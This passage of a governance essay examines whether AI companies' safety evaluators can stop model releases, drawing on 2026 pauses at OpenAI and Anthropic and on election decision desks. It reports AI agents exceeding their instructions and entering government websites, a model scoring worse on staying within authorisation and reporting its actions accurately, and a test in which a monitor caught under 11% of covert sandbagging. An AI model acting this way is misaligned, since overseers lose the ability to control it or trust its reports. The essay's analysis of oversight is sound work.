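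The Axios report of 24 November had many more sources but was even less specific. The employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a prediction. They also described a debate about whether to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson correctly answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that withheld a model from customers but used it for its own research would avoid a public release decision while keeping much of the commercial benefit.

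Some researchers reportedly do have influence over their employers. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising an earlier Axios story, describes a small group of elite researchers who criticise their employers in public and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Competition for talent had raised some of their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They have influence because they would be so hard to replace. An evaluator who grades biology answers probably has much less influence.

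### What a share price adds

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The shares closed 17% higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $17.5 billion.

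Fox's executives could see from the ratings within days how many viewers an unpopular call had lost them, while Anthropic's executives can now watch a share price that changes every minute the market is open. Staff who own shares, possibly including the people who make the findings, can work out how much money a delayed release has cost them.

Anthropic's securities filings also create some pressure in the other direction. In an amended registration document filed on 10 November, the company told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, and said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. American law makes a company liable for material misstatements in such a document, so a falsely reassuring finding now carries a legal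 risk that it would not carry in a blog post. The same law gives lawyers a reason to review every sentence an evaluator writes, which may make the account more accurate or only vaguer.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission against shareholders' profits, but investors can still sell their shares.

Investors have not clearly punished caution so far. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, as Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was pausing general releases of new frontier models, and by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune article. A few volatile days can't show what investors thought of the pause, but the rise is some evidence that a delay need not frighten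 the market. A long delay in which a rival took Anthropic's customers would be a much harder test of investors' patience.

### What OpenAI stopped over Astra

OpenAI made several decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 that are easy to confuse. It paused training twice, restricted work on Astra, released Astra, and then withheld a different model with a similar name.

OpenAI's first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, not the finding about Astra. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its systems. Some of Astra's training stopped too, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

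On the night of 6 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while other work on the model continued. On 18 August OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

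In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. It could argue that it kept this promise, since it announced new controls along with the preliminary finding and stopped any work that did not meet them. But then the full halt that many readers would have expected lasted, at most, as long as it took to write the new standard.

The new controls still took a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much as the work it monitored. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm. This rule makes doubt a reason to stop, which is much safer than what happened at NBC in 2000, when the head of the desk went ahead with a call because nobody could give him a reason to wait. However, the rule applies to training and internal use, not to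 the decision to launch.

There is also good evidence that nobody talked the evaluators out of an unwelcome finding. Irregular, an outside security company, had tested Astra and seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An executive who wanted a lower rating could have cited that result and called the evidence mixed. But OpenAI relied on its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke into hardened software, and gave the model the highest rating it has.

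The decision described in the system card followed the procedure OpenAI published in 2025. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The public account doesn't mention a vote or any dissent.

The terms of the release were fairly strict. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers at first and planned to add vetted defenders later. The Next Web (2026) reported that the public version refuses to write demonstration attacks, and that business customers have no access until an administrator turns it on. Monitors can stop a task that looks unauthorised. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and other filters back up those refusals.

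Even so, one finding in the safety report might have justified a longer wait. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. The researchers concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI's other tests found it better behaved than its predecessor, but the result is still a warning about the reliability of the tests themselves. OpenAI published the finding intact on the same day that its president, Greg Brockman, was telling reporters that Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Reasonable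 people could disagree about whether leadership gave it enough weight.

### The model that did not come out

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without permission. Days later, on 28 September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one measuring whether it stays within what the user has authorised and the other whether it reports its actions accurately.

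This is the best public example of a finding that stopped a release. The evaluators had specific results weeks before the planned launch, and the company gave those results as its reason for stopping it.

It was also an unusually good moment to be cautious. Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and the White House was to host AI executives the next day. Withholding a model that week brought OpenAI praise as well as costs. Jackson (2026) credits the company in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objects that a private business should not be making such a decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University also welcomed the halt, and he asked for a way to determine how OpenAI had decided on it. His request is sensible, because OpenAI has not said whether a rule required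 the halt or an executive chose it.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had already kept a model from the public in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited set of organisations for defensive work. The test results clearly influenced this decision, but Anthropic wrote in the model's safety report that it did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. To their credit, Anthropic's executives went further than their own rules required, but this also means that an evaluator could not have insisted on the restriction.

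In the summer, Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Anthropic had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

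In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay along with the pause on general releases. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic would put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

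In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about 6% of its length. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that could easily be wrong, and it leaves out the main benefit Anthropic wanted, better protection for the model when it arrives. But it suggests that the delay slowed Anthropic's progress only slightly, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution required a large sacrifice.

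| 2026 | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | Its hacking ability, though no rule required the decision |
| Summer | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic: training in some environments | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
| August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | A finding that it could not rule out the Critical threshold |
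| September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Agents exceeding their instructions |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on two tests |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Executives' judgement that safeguards needed to catch up |

### Overruled or obeyed

This record only partly supports the view that AI companies routinely overrule their evaluators. The resignations and the fears that Mills reported fit that view well, but the older cases fit it less well than they first appear to. On GPT-4o, the evaluators finished their tests and a member of the team defended the result. In India, the safety board never had the chance to object. In 2025, testers complained about the time they had, not about executives rejecting their findings. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is also hard to reconcile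 with the idea that executives get the findings they want.

An executive who controls the schedule seldom needs to overrule the evaluators, because a short schedule already limits what they can find. Evaluators given only a week can report their findings accurately and still miss problems that longer testing would have caught.

The table gives only limited support to the opposite reading, that the system works because findings have stopped releases. Only the GPT-6.1 entry clearly shows this. With Mythos Preview, executives found the results persuasive but remained free to ignore them. The finding on Astra forced OpenAI to add safeguards and delayed parts of the work, but the model was on sale four weeks after the preliminary finding. That may have been the right outcome, since a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, not necessarily a ban. The three training pauses show that the companies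 react to accidents, since they followed incidents in which models had already done something they should not have. Anthropic's November decisions show that a chief executive who wants to slow down can do so.

In 2026, findings changed what companies did when their leaders were willing to listen, and in the second half of the year those leaders had unusually strong reasons to listen. This narrower claim fits the evidence better than either reading.

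### The disputes nobody hears about

Both readings rely on public cases, which are not a fair sample. Suppose evaluators make 20 serious objections in a year and win half. The companies announce eight of the ten wins, because restraint looks responsible. Of the ten evaluators who lose, nine say nothing and one talks to a reporter. The public hears of eight wins and one defeat, and concludes that evaluators win 89% of the time.

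Now suppose that most wins are dull. An evaluator asks for another week and gets it, and only one of the ten wins ever becomes known. Four of the ten losers talk to reporters. The public now sees evaluators winning 20% of the time, although the true figure is still half. In general, if evaluators win a share w of disputes, and wins and defeats become public with probabilities a and b, the share of wins that outsiders see is

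wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

Nobody outside the companies knows a or b, and both have probably changed. The cases from 2022 to 2025 became public through former employees and unnamed sources, who had defeats and grievances to report. Most of the 2026 cases of restraint came from company announcements, made while executives were publicly calling for a slowdown. This difference in sources could make evaluators appear to have gone from losing to winning even if their influence had not changed.

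An evaluator who expects to lose a dispute over a worrying result may call the result inconclusive instead, leaving no objection for anyone to uphold or reject. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, for reasons the researchers dispute, may have made that choice more tempting.

Even a breach of a clear rule can take a long time to surface. The India test happened in 2022 and became public in June 2024, after a researcher left OpenAI and talked about it. Microsoft at first denied it.

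## Separating the safety finding from the decision to release

American networks have spent more than sixty years learning to protect factual judgements from people who want a particular answer. An AI company can copy their methods only where evaluating a model's safety is like calling an election, and the two jobs differ in several important ways.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A wrong race call seldom lasts long, because officials finish counting and everyone can see who won. CBS could therefore tell the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that its method had produced only six bad calls in more than 2,000 races since the 1960s. No AI company could give a comparable figure for its safety findings. If evaluators wrongly clear a model and someone uses it to plan an attack, investigators may never find out that a model helped. If they wrongly judge a model dangerous, the company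 adds safeguards, no harm follows, and everyone assumes the safeguards worked. The easiest errors to expose are false claims that a model can't do something, since an outsider can refute them by getting the model to do it.

Fear of public embarrassment therefore gives evaluators less protection in an AI company. When Rupert Murdoch told Jared Kushner that "the numbers are the numbers", both men knew that Arizona would soon publish the official count. An executive who pressures an evaluator may never face a similar public check. Written records and rules set in advance still work, because they don't depend on anyone learning the truth later. A company could also create a rough substitute for the official count by having a different team retest some models months after release, with more time and newer techniques.

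Calling a race is almost purely a question of fact, but deciding whether to release a model also involves weighing harm against benefit, and evaluators have no special skill at that. A decision desk's firewall therefore also suits the safety finding at an AI company, but a firewall around the whole release decision would shut out people with relevant things to say.

Even the finding is less clear-cut than an election result. "Biden won Arizona" has one meaning, but whether a model gives "serious" help to someone making a weapon depends on how much help counts as serious. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because the companies used words such as "severe" without conditions that an outsider could check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unsolved problems how to get developers to apply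 such criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. This vagueness lets an executive change a finding by arguing about what a word means, without disputing any evidence.

The biggest practical difference is where the data come from. News organisations could split the cost of a shared count, VNS, and check a suspicious total against a county's own figures. Evaluators get the model, the computing power to run it and the time to study it from the company whose launch they may delay. A second source of data, which could have kept several desks from making a wrong call in 2000, is therefore the hardest protection to give evaluators. An outside evaluator comes closest to providing one, but it usually needs the company's cooperation too.

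A company can at least promise resources in advance and record what the evaluators received. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, companies should give the people responsible for risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power. They must also tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources their evaluators had. This reporting makes an under-resourced test harder to hide, although it doesn't give evaluators more time.

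Finally, a company can keep training a model after evaluators have tested it, whereas voters have already cast their ballots when a desk calls a race. A finding should therefore specify the exact version it covers and lapse if the company changes the model in a way that could affect the finding. If a company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its safety argument, the Code sensibly requires it to finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

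### Settling the threshold before anyone has a score

A company that wants to protect the safety finding has six choices to make, listed here roughly in the order they arise. Published work on AI risk governance supports some of the answers. Others are inferences from a handful of election nights, and nobody has tested them in an AI company.

The company must first choose the threshold, the tests and the rule for unclear results. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends doing most of this work before the final training run begins. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company that plans well ahead of a release is under less pressure to compromise to meet a date. The new model's score is also unknown at that stage, so nobody can choose a threshold to suit it.

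They give an invented example in which a company must reach a stated level of security if its model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The company chose that level to keep the yearly risk of damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. They concede that it is hard with current methods to connect a test score to an amount of harm in this way. But even a rough rule limits the arguments people can have after the test, because it settles in advance which scores trigger the security requirement.

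Google DeepMind, by contrast, has made one of its thresholds less precise. The threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the February 2025 version of the company's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Two honest people could now look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold, and the one who wanted to launch could argue that it hadn't.

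The case against fixing everything early is that tests become outdated. Researchers may find a better way to bring out a model's hidden skills, and evaluators who had to follow last year's plan would miss those skills. Rigid commitments can also distort the assessment, as Holden Karnofsky said of Anthropic's promise to pause.

A reasonable compromise is to let evaluators add tests at any time but make it difficult for anyone to drop a test or loosen a threshold. A looser threshold would apply only from the next model onwards. If a test was plainly broken, the company could replace it immediately but would have to publish the results of both the old and new tests, as OpenAI did with Astra's biology tests. The EU's Code requires a log of how and why a framework has changed, but it is too lenient because it lets a company confirm the framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on the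 market, when evaluators will usually have results already.

The rule for unclear results belongs in the same document. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for tests that understate what a model can do, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. If the threshold is 60% and evaluators think that better techniques might add ten points to a model's score, they should clear the model only if it scores below 50%. A score between 50% and 60% would mean "not ruled out", and the company would treat the model as above the threshold until further tests showed otherwise.

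Some executives will dislike having a third answer because it looks indecisive. CBS had the same worry about election nights, but decided after 2000 that it should be willing to "trade the illusion of certainty for genuine credibility".

### How many people must sign

Fox and ABC required their analysts to be unanimous, so one analyst's doubts could stop a correct call as well as a mistaken one.

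Suppose three evaluators each have a one in ten chance of misjudging whether a model is safe, and their errors are unrelated. If all three must sign before the company can call a model safe, a dangerous model gets through 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but at least one evaluator wrongly objects to a safe model 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). If two signatures are enough, the error rate is 2.8% for dangerous and safe models alike. Unanimity would protect less than these figures suggest, because real evaluators share data, as the election decision desks did in 2000, and so can make the same errors.

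Requiring evaluators to be unanimous is workable when their finding is separate from the decision to release. Whether a 27% rate of false objections is tolerable depends on what an objection does. At Fox, it meant that the network made no call in a race. If an objection at an AI company stopped the product from being released, a unanimity rule would block far too many releases, and everyone would know which evaluator to pressure. But if an objection only changes the finding from "below the threshold" to "not ruled out", the company can still release the model with stronger safeguards, or an executive can take responsibility for releasing it without them.

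The rules should also require all the signers to agree before finding that a model is below the threshold, but not before raising an alarm. Otherwise a single complacent evaluator could suppress a warning from the other two. A decision desk doesn't face this problem because it makes no call when its analysts disagree, which is already the cautious outcome, whereas a company with a launch date has to write the cautious outcome into its rules.

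Three signers are probably enough, as long as at least one did not help design the tests and all write down their judgements before discussing them. Those written judgements would give outsiders evidence that the signers really agreed, which ABC's pairs never left. Any dissent should stay attached to the finding. The experts who know most about how the tests can fail should be signers, not just advisers, as Christopher Achen was to ABC's desk in 2000.

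### What the evaluators may know

ABC kept its analysts away from television sets after the 2000 election so that they wouldn't know what other networks had called. Carl Gottlieb, a veteran broadcast journalist, told Next TV at the time that "the temptation not to be last is always going to be very great". Evaluators will feel similar pressure if they know that a rival has just launched a model and that their own company has scheduled a launch event for next week.

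But evaluators need some of the same information to do their work. Under the EU's Code, tests should match how people are expected to use a model, including the tools it will have, so evaluators have to know what the company plans to sell. They can also learn from a rival's release. If outsiders have just found a new way to make a competitor's model write working attack code, evaluators should try it on the model they are testing.

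The company can deal with this by separating technical news from commercial news. Evaluators should hear about planned tools, planned safeguards, who will have access, and any new technique for getting past a model's defences. They don't need revenue forecasts or the names of waiting customers. A rival's release of a similar model shouldn't by itself count as evidence of safety, because it shows only that the rival was willing to release it. ABC's analysts learned little from rivals' calls in 2000, and evaluators would learn even less from rivals' releases, since each AI company has a different model.

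Hiding the launch date is harder, because people talk and someone has to book the computers. It is more realistic to give evaluators a period instead of a date, such as 20 working days from when they receive the version the company intends to release. If engineers deliver the model a week late, the launch moves by a week and the test stays the same length. One coordinator, who doesn't sign the finding, could handle the calendar and pass on technical news from outside. This arrangement is inferred from the NBC and CBS desks, and a small company with ten people in one room would struggle to follow it.

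### One channel for management's questions

Executives have good reasons to question evaluators. They may need to know how long a test will take, what result would change the finding, or whether a fault in the test could explain a surprising score. But evaluators can take a powerful person's question as an instruction, especially when that person keeps asking it.

An AI company could improve on ABC's use of a single senior producer by requiring communication to be in writing. Anyone with a stake in the launch would send questions to one named person on the evaluation side, who would log them and show every signer both the questions and the answers. Questions about evidence would be welcome. Reminders of what a delay would cost would also go into the log, where the board could read them.

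A single channel could slow down ordinary technical work, and it could lead people to apply pressure in private conversations or messages instead. The first problem is easy to avoid, because the rule needs to cover only executives and the product and sales teams. Engineers who trained the model can still talk freely with evaluators about how it works. The second problem has no complete solution, but a rule against private approaches gives an evaluator something to cite when the head of product stops by, and it makes the approach a breach that other people can report.

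The finding also needs to reach senior leaders unchanged. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have a reason to pass on good news, so senior leaders may see only a small fraction of what they need to know about risk. The evaluators' signed text should therefore go directly to the chief executive and the board committee responsible for safety, and a product manager's summary should not replace it.

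Evaluators should also sign and lock their finding before anyone with a product to launch sees a draft. Under Amazon's framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, evaluators report a model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president for the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president needs to know, since that team will have to fix the problem, but should not see the finding until it is locked.

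### Launch day without a finding

Evaluators will eventually reach a planned launch date without an answer. If the launch goes ahead, a manager can get a release by scheduling too little time for the evaluation, but if it must wait indefinitely, an evaluator who dislikes the model can block it by never finishing. OpenAI guards against the second risk by letting its leadership decide without its Safety Advisory Group, but this leaves a manager able to get a release by cutting the evaluation short.

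A better default is to treat an unfinished finding as "not ruled out". The company could then launch on time if it already had the safeguards required for a model above the threshold, perhaps with access limited to vetted customers. It would have to wait if it lacked those safeguards or planned to publish the model's weights.

The main advantage of this rule is that it would change executives' incentives months before a launch. Under most current arrangements, an executive who wants a quick launch benefits from a short test, because running out of time counts as finding no problems. If running out of time meant a restricted launch, the same executive would want to give the evaluators the model early and enough computing power to test it.

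Evaluators could abuse the rule by working slowly, so they should have to state what is missing, why it matters and how long they need, and they should get one extension. If they still have no answer when it ends, the board committee should decide whether to allow more time or accept that the question can't be settled. Often it can't be, and an election decision desk in that position would say the race is "too close to call".

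Under the Code, a company can deliver its full report on a model up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. But it must still complete the risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and it must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model.

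### Who may override, and what they must write

An executive should be able to override the usual consequence of a finding but not the finding itself. Someone who thinks the evaluators made a mistake can ask different people to repeat the test, and both results stay on the record. Someone who accepts the finding but wants to release the model without the safeguards it would normally require is making a release decision, and should say so.

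One named person should hold this power. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, advises against splitting responsibility for risk between executives because doing so can dilute it. The person should have to state which finding they are setting aside and what benefit justifies the risk, and write down what would make them withdraw the model. The Code already comes close to requiring this last step, since companies must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. That requirement is valuable because it commits an executive to a test they could later fail.

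Anyone who overrode a finding because they doubted the evidence would have to say what they doubted. Jay Wallace could not have done this over Nevada if his only reason was that the call was "for all the marbles".

The board committee should receive the written reasons before the release and have a fixed period, perhaps three working days, to object. Without this wait, the board would learn about a risky release at about the same time as customers. The public should see the reasons too, but not always immediately, since a full account of a model's hacking skills might help people misuse the model. The company could set a publication date in advance, say 90 days after release, and let someone other than the executive who made the override decide which technical details to remove. Both periods are guesses, as neither the election cases nor the published work on AI supports a particular number.

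Executives who hold back a model that evaluators have cleared should also record their reasons, but they can hold it back without waiting for the board. If they keep using the model inside the company, they still need a safety finding about the version that staff will use.

The drawback of all this paperwork is that the more embarrassing an override becomes, the more an executive will want the evaluators to produce a finding that makes it unnecessary. Companies should therefore treat an occasional override, with good reasons, as a normal use of the power. An executive who can openly accept that a model is dangerous and explain why they are releasing it anyway has less need to argue with the evaluators about the danger.

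### Four ways to allot the power

A company can divide the power to release a model between evaluators, executives and directors in at least four ways. Banks and many other companies use a scheme called the three lines of defence, which Schuett has adapted to AI. The first line consists of the managers who build and sell products and are responsible for the risks. The second line advises and challenges them, and the third, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board. An evaluation team that judges a model but doesn't decide on its release would belong in the second line.

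| Arrangement | What happens after an adverse finding | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators advise | An executive can release the model anyway | One person is clearly responsible | A finding that stays secret is easy to ignore |
| Evaluators can veto | They can stop the release | It is hard to rush a dangerous model out | Pressure shifts to the evaluators and their tests |
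| Evaluators and executives must agree | The release stops unless both sign | Silence doesn't count as consent | Either side can stall, and they share the blame |
| A board committee decides | Directors weigh the finding and the benefits | They are further from the launch | They know mostly what executives tell them |

The most common arrangement is for evaluators to advise and others to decide, and it is the easiest to defend in principle. Campos and colleagues argue that the people who make decisions about risk should be separate from those who advise on them, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Code similarly presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of risk assessment doesn't also run research or product development. But advisers can have very little influence. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory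 committee and only 50% for that committee's ability to challenge management.

A veto would fix this weakness by turning the advisers into decision-makers. Decision desks have something close to a veto, which works because the analysts and the network have to answer nearly the same question. Evaluators with a veto would have to decide whether a model was useful enough to let through, and that judgment would start to influence how they interpret the test results.

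Joint agreement differs from a veto mainly in that the release doesn't go ahead if the evaluators say nothing. This is an advantage for a team that is short of time. Anthropic's old rule required joint agreement between its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them, and a person who does both has to challenge their own decisions. Joint agreement also does nothing about undue delay, as Fox's desk found over Nevada.

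Board committees are rarer. Naver, a South Korean internet company, says its board or the board's risk management committee makes the final decision. Directors are supposed to take a longer view than managers, and they can replace a chief executive who keeps ignoring warnings. But Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on information from the executives they oversee, so they need an independent ally inside the company. A committee that had to approve every minor update would soon approve them all with little review.

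A mixture seems best. The evaluators alone would control the finding. If they found a model below the threshold, an executive would decide whether to release it. If they found it above the threshold or couldn't rule that out, the executive could still release it with the safeguards the framework required. To release it with anything less, the executive would need the consent of the board committee, which would receive the signed finding along with the executive's reasons. The directors would then see only a few cases a year, all of them difficult, and would hear from the evaluators directly.

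Under this arrangement, the three-day wait would be enough for smaller departures, such as using a different safeguard that the executive believes is just as strong. Anything that left the public less protected would require consent. The committee, not the executive, should settle any dispute about which rule applies.

The evidence for any of these arrangements is thin. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines of defence reduce risk, although three-quarters of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisations used them. There is some evidence that internal audit helps. The case for the mixture rests on reasoning and what went wrong at a few news organisations, so a company that adopted it should expect to revise it.

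### Accountability, caution and narrow tests

Someone has to be responsible for each release, and the mixture leaves most releases to an executive. Many executives would say they must always have the last word because they answer for the company. But accountability requires other people to be able to see what an executive knew, so a chief executive who can edit the finding can't properly be held to account for ignoring it. Executives also answer mainly to shareholders, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company. That is a good reason to put a committee between the executive and the riskiest releases, though directors must consider shareholders too.

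Evaluators can also be wrong, and they have a reason to be overcautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but few will thank them for a useful model released on time. The AP's caution served it well in Florida but made it hours slower than Fox in 2024. An executive who doubts an alarm should be able to have a second team repeat the test quickly, and a company should track false alarms as carefully as the dangers its evaluators miss. A company can do both without letting the person responsible for the launch date decide which alarms are false.

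The objection about narrow tests is the hardest to answer. If an adverse finding can stop a release, management has a motive to keep evaluators from looking where they might find something. It can classify a model as an update that needs no new tests, or leave a danger off the list of those to test for. This motive is strongest when evaluators have a veto, but it exists to some degree whenever findings have consequences, including under the mixture proposed here.

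Companies' tests are already narrow even though most evaluators have no veto, so weakening evaluators' power would not be enough to broaden the tests. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies zero for their commitments to look for unknown dangers, and the other three no more than 10%. It would be more useful to let evaluators add a test without permission, and to require some open-ended exploration of every major model, as the EU's Code does. The decision that a model needs no new evaluation should itself be a signed finding with reasons, because it is the easiest way to avoid all the other findings.

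Written safety arguments, known as safety cases, could also help, depending on who writes them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some researchers want safety cases to be a key input to release decisions, but says it is still an open question whether they suit such a fast-changing technology. Because a safety case argues for a release, the team that wants the release should write it, and the evaluators should look for flaws in it, including any danger it omits.

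## Protecting the evaluators' jobs, budget and freedom to speak

A company can leave its evaluators' finding unchanged and then get rid of the evaluators. Fox stood by its Arizona call in 2020, but two of the editors behind it, Bill Sammon and Chris Stirewalt, left within three months. The next team then knows which findings are unwelcome without being told. Signed findings and logged questions help only if the signers expect to keep their jobs.

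### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

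OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. It first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October OpenAI called this a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

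The researchers gave more detail in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes three different cases. Korbak dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation, and they say he made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.

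Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning. The letter says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

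All three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra's design and how hard the model was to monitor. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly looked through the researchers' own phones and found that their Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. People who care about security often use disappearing messages, but an honest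 person who uses them cannot prove what they said.

It is uncertain how much METR had to do with the dismissals. Korbak's account and the timing, about a month after METR published its report on the attack, suggest a connection. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and the reason it gave Wang had nothing to do with METR. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending METR's work. In November, however, OpenAI signed METR and three other organisations to a pilot in which they would make assessments inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

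Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Outsiders can't judge the case without those answers. They would also need to know whether OpenAI had a written rule at the time, and whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs.

The public evidence proves neither the alleged retaliation nor the alleged misconduct, but the procedure was poor either way. OpenAI dismissed people who had been helping to check its conduct, gave at least one of them no written reason, and is not known to have asked anyone independent of management to review the decision first. It also described three different cases with one phrase, so colleagues can't tell which conduct to avoid, and their safest choice is to avoid outside evaluators altogether.

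OpenAI has had similar disputes before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Early in 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders may be unable to tell a valid reason from a pretext, so someone with no stake in the launch needs to examine the reason before the dismissal takes effect.

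### Boeing's certifiers

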